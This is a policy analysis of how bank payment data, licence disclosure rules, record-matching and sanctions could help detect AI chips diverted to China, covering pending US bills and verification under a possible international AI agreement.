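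Customs statistics can help investigators decide where to look. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 11,400 servers at Earthmade's price, although some of it could reflect record-keeping differences between the two countries. The figures do not identify a buyer, but they give investigators a reason to start with payments from Malaysian companies to server sellers in those two years. Diverters probably make up a larger share of that group, which would mean fewer false alerts.

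## What rules and agreements payment monitoring would need

An investigator would have needed records from a bank, a server maker and the export authorities to follow Hao Global's order from its funding to its supposed Thai customer. American law provides several ways to get such records once a criminal investigation is under way, but far fewer ways to compare them before anyone suspects a crime. The government could change this in at least four ways, some of which need far more new law than others.

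| Change | Who would hold the data | Legal basis today | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search term or alert for accelerators | Banks and FinCEN | Banks already have to report suspected export evasion | A few analysts, plus bank staff time |
| Disclosure of who is paying, as a condition of an export licence | The buyer, the seller and BIS | BIS can probably add this to its existing conditions | Extra paperwork on every licensed order |
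| Matching payments with customs and seller records | Banks, sellers and export authorities | Apparently none that covers all three | A new system, with no published estimate |
| Sanctions on the buyers' financiers | OFAC and the banks that freeze the money | No order aimed at chip diversion | Little money, but a real risk of retaliation |

### A search term for accelerators

As of December 2026, FinCEN does not appear to have created a search term specifically for accelerators. Banks can already report suspected chip diversion under the global export-evasion term, so a separate term would mainly make those reports easier to find and count.

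An accelerator alert would cost the government little. The Russia alerts drew 333 reports in about a year. If an accelerator alert drew as many and each took an analyst two days, three analysts could review them all. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that each extra BIS employee costs $240,000 a year, so three would cost about $720,000 a year. Banks together would probably spend more, because they would also have to review payments they never report.

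An alert could describe a typical case, such as a dormant company that pays a server maker days after receiving the same sum from a logistics firm in Hong Kong. That could help a bank recognise servers that the payment message describes as "IT equipment", which a search term does not do. Smugglers would read a public alert too, so FinCEN might share the most specific details with banks privately, through the FinCEN Exchange. FinCEN could also publish how many reports turned out to involve a violation, which it did not do for the Russia alerts.

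### Asking who is paying

BIS could require licence applicants to name everyone funding a purchase and to report any change before the goods ship. It already sets comparable conditions. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The ALX Solutions case suggests what such a rule might reveal. Prosecutors allege that the company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than the stated end users, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A disclosure would have either exposed this discrepancy or, if false, given prosecutors a written statement to check against bank records.

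That could matter in court, because the committee considers criminal export violations extremely hard to prove. It wants chief executives to certify high-risk licence applications personally, with penalties for knowing or reckless falsehoods. Its proposal doesn't require them to certify the source of the money, but BIS could easily add that requirement.

The condition would miss smugglers who never apply for a licence. Hao Global, for example, bought its baseboards inside the United States, where it didn't need one. The condition would cover more sales now that exports to Malaysia and several other countries generally need a licence. Under that rule, anyone applying accurately for a licence for Earthmade's alleged orders would have had to explain why two shipping companies were paying for servers.

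Disclosure would also reveal Chinese money behind purchases that involve no smuggling. The committee cites a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of Aolani's earlier hardware. Somebody else had to be supplying money or credit, and BIS could have learned who through disclosure. That would have shown who was likely to use the accelerators, but not whether anyone planned to move them to China.

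Knowing who will use the accelerators may soon become more useful. According to Eastland, a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies' access to large clusters of chips abroad. If renting these clusters becomes illegal for some customers, their rental payments will be direct evidence of a violation.

### Comparing records without pooling them

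Section 314(b) covers sharing only among financial institutions, so a routine comparison of bank, seller and customs records would probably need legislation.

The parties could compare records without putting them all in one database. For each export above some value, BIS could send the exporter's bank the invoice number, the amount and the declared buyer. The bank would reply only whether the payer's name and country matched, and BIS could ask for the payer's name only if they did not. For larger searches, the parties could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

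Comparing countries would not have flagged Earthmade, but comparing names might have. Hao Global's payment to Lenovo would have passed both checks because Hao Global really was the buyer on the invoice, and the discrepancy was in the payment before that one.

Honest buyers also have other companies pay for them, including parent companies and lenders. Suppose 50 of 10,000 orders are diversions, and the payer's name doesn't match the buyer's in 60 percent of diversions and 10 percent of honest orders. Comparing the names would flag 30 diversions and 995 honest orders, so about 3 percent of alerts would be correct. A mismatch would work better as one item in a buyer's risk score than as a reason to stop a shipment.

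Avellar and Grunewald propose an online BIS platform that would compare exporters' customer checks with licences and shipping records. Adding the payer's name to that platform would presumably cost less than building a separate system. But BIS would then hold a list of who buys accelerators and who pays for them, which foreign spies and competitors would want to see.

### Sanctioning the financiers

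The president could order OFAC to freeze the property of anyone who knowingly finances diverted accelerators. The order would apply to a company that supplies the money but never handles the goods.

OFAC would need the financier's name, probably from a prosecution or an intelligence agency, before it could impose sanctions. Banks would then have to report any property they froze, which might identify other accounts. The threat of sanctions would probably work best against an established logistics or trading company that needs dollars for its ordinary business, since a shell company set up for one order has little to lose.

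### What the two bills would do

Congress has been considering two bills that bear on who buys accelerators, though neither sets rules for payments.

The Chip Security Act would require exported accelerators to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, such as location checks or audits. The June 2026 text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department verify an exported accelerator's ownership and location and keep a record of its current end user. The department could also demand information for that record from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing or exporting the accelerator.

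The bill's operative provisions do not mention banks. Commerce might argue that it needs to know who paid to identify the end user, but that would be a generous reading of the bill. The requirements don't apply to accelerators inside the United States, so the record would begin only when an accelerator left the country. A reliable record of end users would still make payment data more useful, because investigators could compare the payer with the registered user.

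The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier version would require ten more BIS employees and cost the agency $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expected companies to have the required information readily available, and estimated that complying would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which it classes a private-sector mandate as expensive. These figures give a rough idea of what a disclosure rule might cost, though tracing money through several companies would take more work than naming an end user.

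As of November, the Trump administration had commented on the bill but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had approved it for inclusion in the annual defence package, reportedly with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the final wording could differ from the June text.

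The *Suppressing Tactics of Prohibited Shells Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or STOP Shells Act, would write into law much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. The bill would make a general suspension harder, because the Commerce Secretary could exempt companies only case by case, on national security grounds.

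This would give sellers and banks a stronger reason to ask who owns a buyer, but it would not have covered Hao Global, whose real owner was Hsu. GovInfo's *Suppressing Tactics of Prohibited Shells Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill went to a House committee in July 2025, and Eastland does not name it among the bills that leaders cleared for the defence package.

### Payment monitoring under an AI agreement

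If governments ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. They count financial intelligence, along with satellite images and customs data, among the "national technical means" that a country can use without the other side's consent. Shell companies can defeat financial intelligence, and the other methods can also be evaded, so they suggest combining several.

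Their precedent is a bank's suspicion report in the early 2010s that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. It shows that a report can start a complicated case, but it is weak evidence that this would work for accelerators, because a payment for servers usually looks like ordinary business, while a bribe is illegal whoever receives it.

Avellar and Grunewald also assess ten methods for checking chip exports. Six concern where the chips are, two who buys them, and two how they are used. They don't include payment tracing, but they don't argue against it either. They looked for checks that could be in place within about a year, at reasonable cost and with existing laws or technology. They concentrated on what BIS, exporters and independent auditors could do, whereas payment records belong mainly to banks and the Treasury. Elsewhere they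 cite section 314(b), a provision from finance, as a model for cloud companies that need to spot a customer spreading its work among them.

One check they rate highly measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server, which puts an upper limit on the distance between them. They estimate that software development would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check could show where the accelerators went, which payment data doesn't, but only once somebody has installed and connected them. Payment data covers the weeks between the deposit and delivery, so the two methods could complement each other.

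Whether a country can really monitor payments without anyone's consent depends on the purchase.

| Purchase | What the United States could see alone | Whose help it would need to see more |
|---|---|---|
| A front company pays an American seller in dollars | The payer, the amount and the seller's invoice | The front company's bank, for the source of the money |
| A Chinese company pays a Singapore reseller in dollars | Probably both names, if an American bank clears the payment | Singapore's authorities, for the invoice and account records |
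| The same company pays the reseller in yuan | Probably nothing | Chinese or Singaporean authorities |
| A Chinese company buys Chinese accelerators at home | Nothing | China's authorities |

American investigators can subpoena some foreign bank records, but a bank may refuse because its own country's law forbids disclosure. They can therefore act alone mainly in tracing the last payment to an American seller, and they need foreign cooperation to trace much of the rest.

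Purchases inside China are becoming more important. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. Many of these chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, but an agreement that limited total computing power would have to count them.

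China would have an even harder time monitoring the United States this way. When an American AI company buys from Nvidia, the money moves between American banks, and China has no ordinary way to see it. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object to an arrangement that lets Washington see some of China's purchases while American purchases stay hidden. Both countries could agree to report large purchases and answer questions about particular payments, but verification would then depend on their promises and no longer be fully unilateral. Wasil and colleagues note that satellite monitoring also works better when a treaty forbids interference and provides for data exchange.

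An agreement could also give investigators a declared total to compare with the payments. Suppose a country declares that it bought 100,000 accelerators, while bank records show $4.2 billion going to server sellers. At Earthmade's price of about $35,000 each, the declared purchases would cost $3.5 billion, and the other $700 million could have bought 20,000 more. But prices in the known cases range from about $23,000 to $50,000, so 100,000 accelerators could cost from $2.3 billion to $5 billion. Inspectors would need the invoices to know whether the declaration left any out. They would also need another method to catch a forbidden training run on declared accelerators, because such a run might require no new purchase.

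### Objections and replies

Searching accelerator orders would reveal companies' business plans, and nearly all of those companies would be honest. Limiting the search to orders above, say, $5 million would protect most small buyers. A smuggler could split a purchase to stay below the limit, but a $352 million purchase would take at least 71 orders. Authorities could also delete the results for any order they cleared. The Chip Security Act requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it strengthens the tracking requirements. Payment monitoring would need protections at least as strong, and a rule against using the data for unrelated investigations.

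Banks might also drop lawful customers. If a small Malaysian distributor earns its bank a few thousand dollars a year, closing the account may be cheaper than investigating one large order. The government could make such checks easier by letting the bank confirm a licence directly, or by protecting a bank that reports a payment and receives no instruction to stop it within a few days. That protection would tempt banks to report everything, so it would have to cover only reports that give a specific reason for suspicion.

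The risk of retaliation varies with the measure. China has little reason to respond to a new search term for American banks. If Washington froze a Chinese financier's dollars, Beijing could forbid its banks to cooperate or restrict exports that American companies need. Washington could start with the domestic measures and sanction only financiers whose role a court case has established. This would probably mean few sanctions, since many of the people involved will never appear in an American court.

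More monitoring would also give Chinese buyers a reason to fund their front companies in yuan, where American banks wouldn't see the transfers, even if the final payment to an American seller stayed in dollars. A licence condition would work better than bank monitoring in such cases, because an applicant would have to name its funders whatever currency those funders used.

Buyers could go further and stop buying American products. A former congressman writing in Townhall voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He now says those rules encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites with no American parts, and he fears the new chip bills will have the same effect. He is not writing about payment monitoring, and asking who is paying is a small burden compared with requiring a licence. But customers will judge the rules together, and if a buyer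 switches to Huawei, the United States loses both the sale and access to the payment record.
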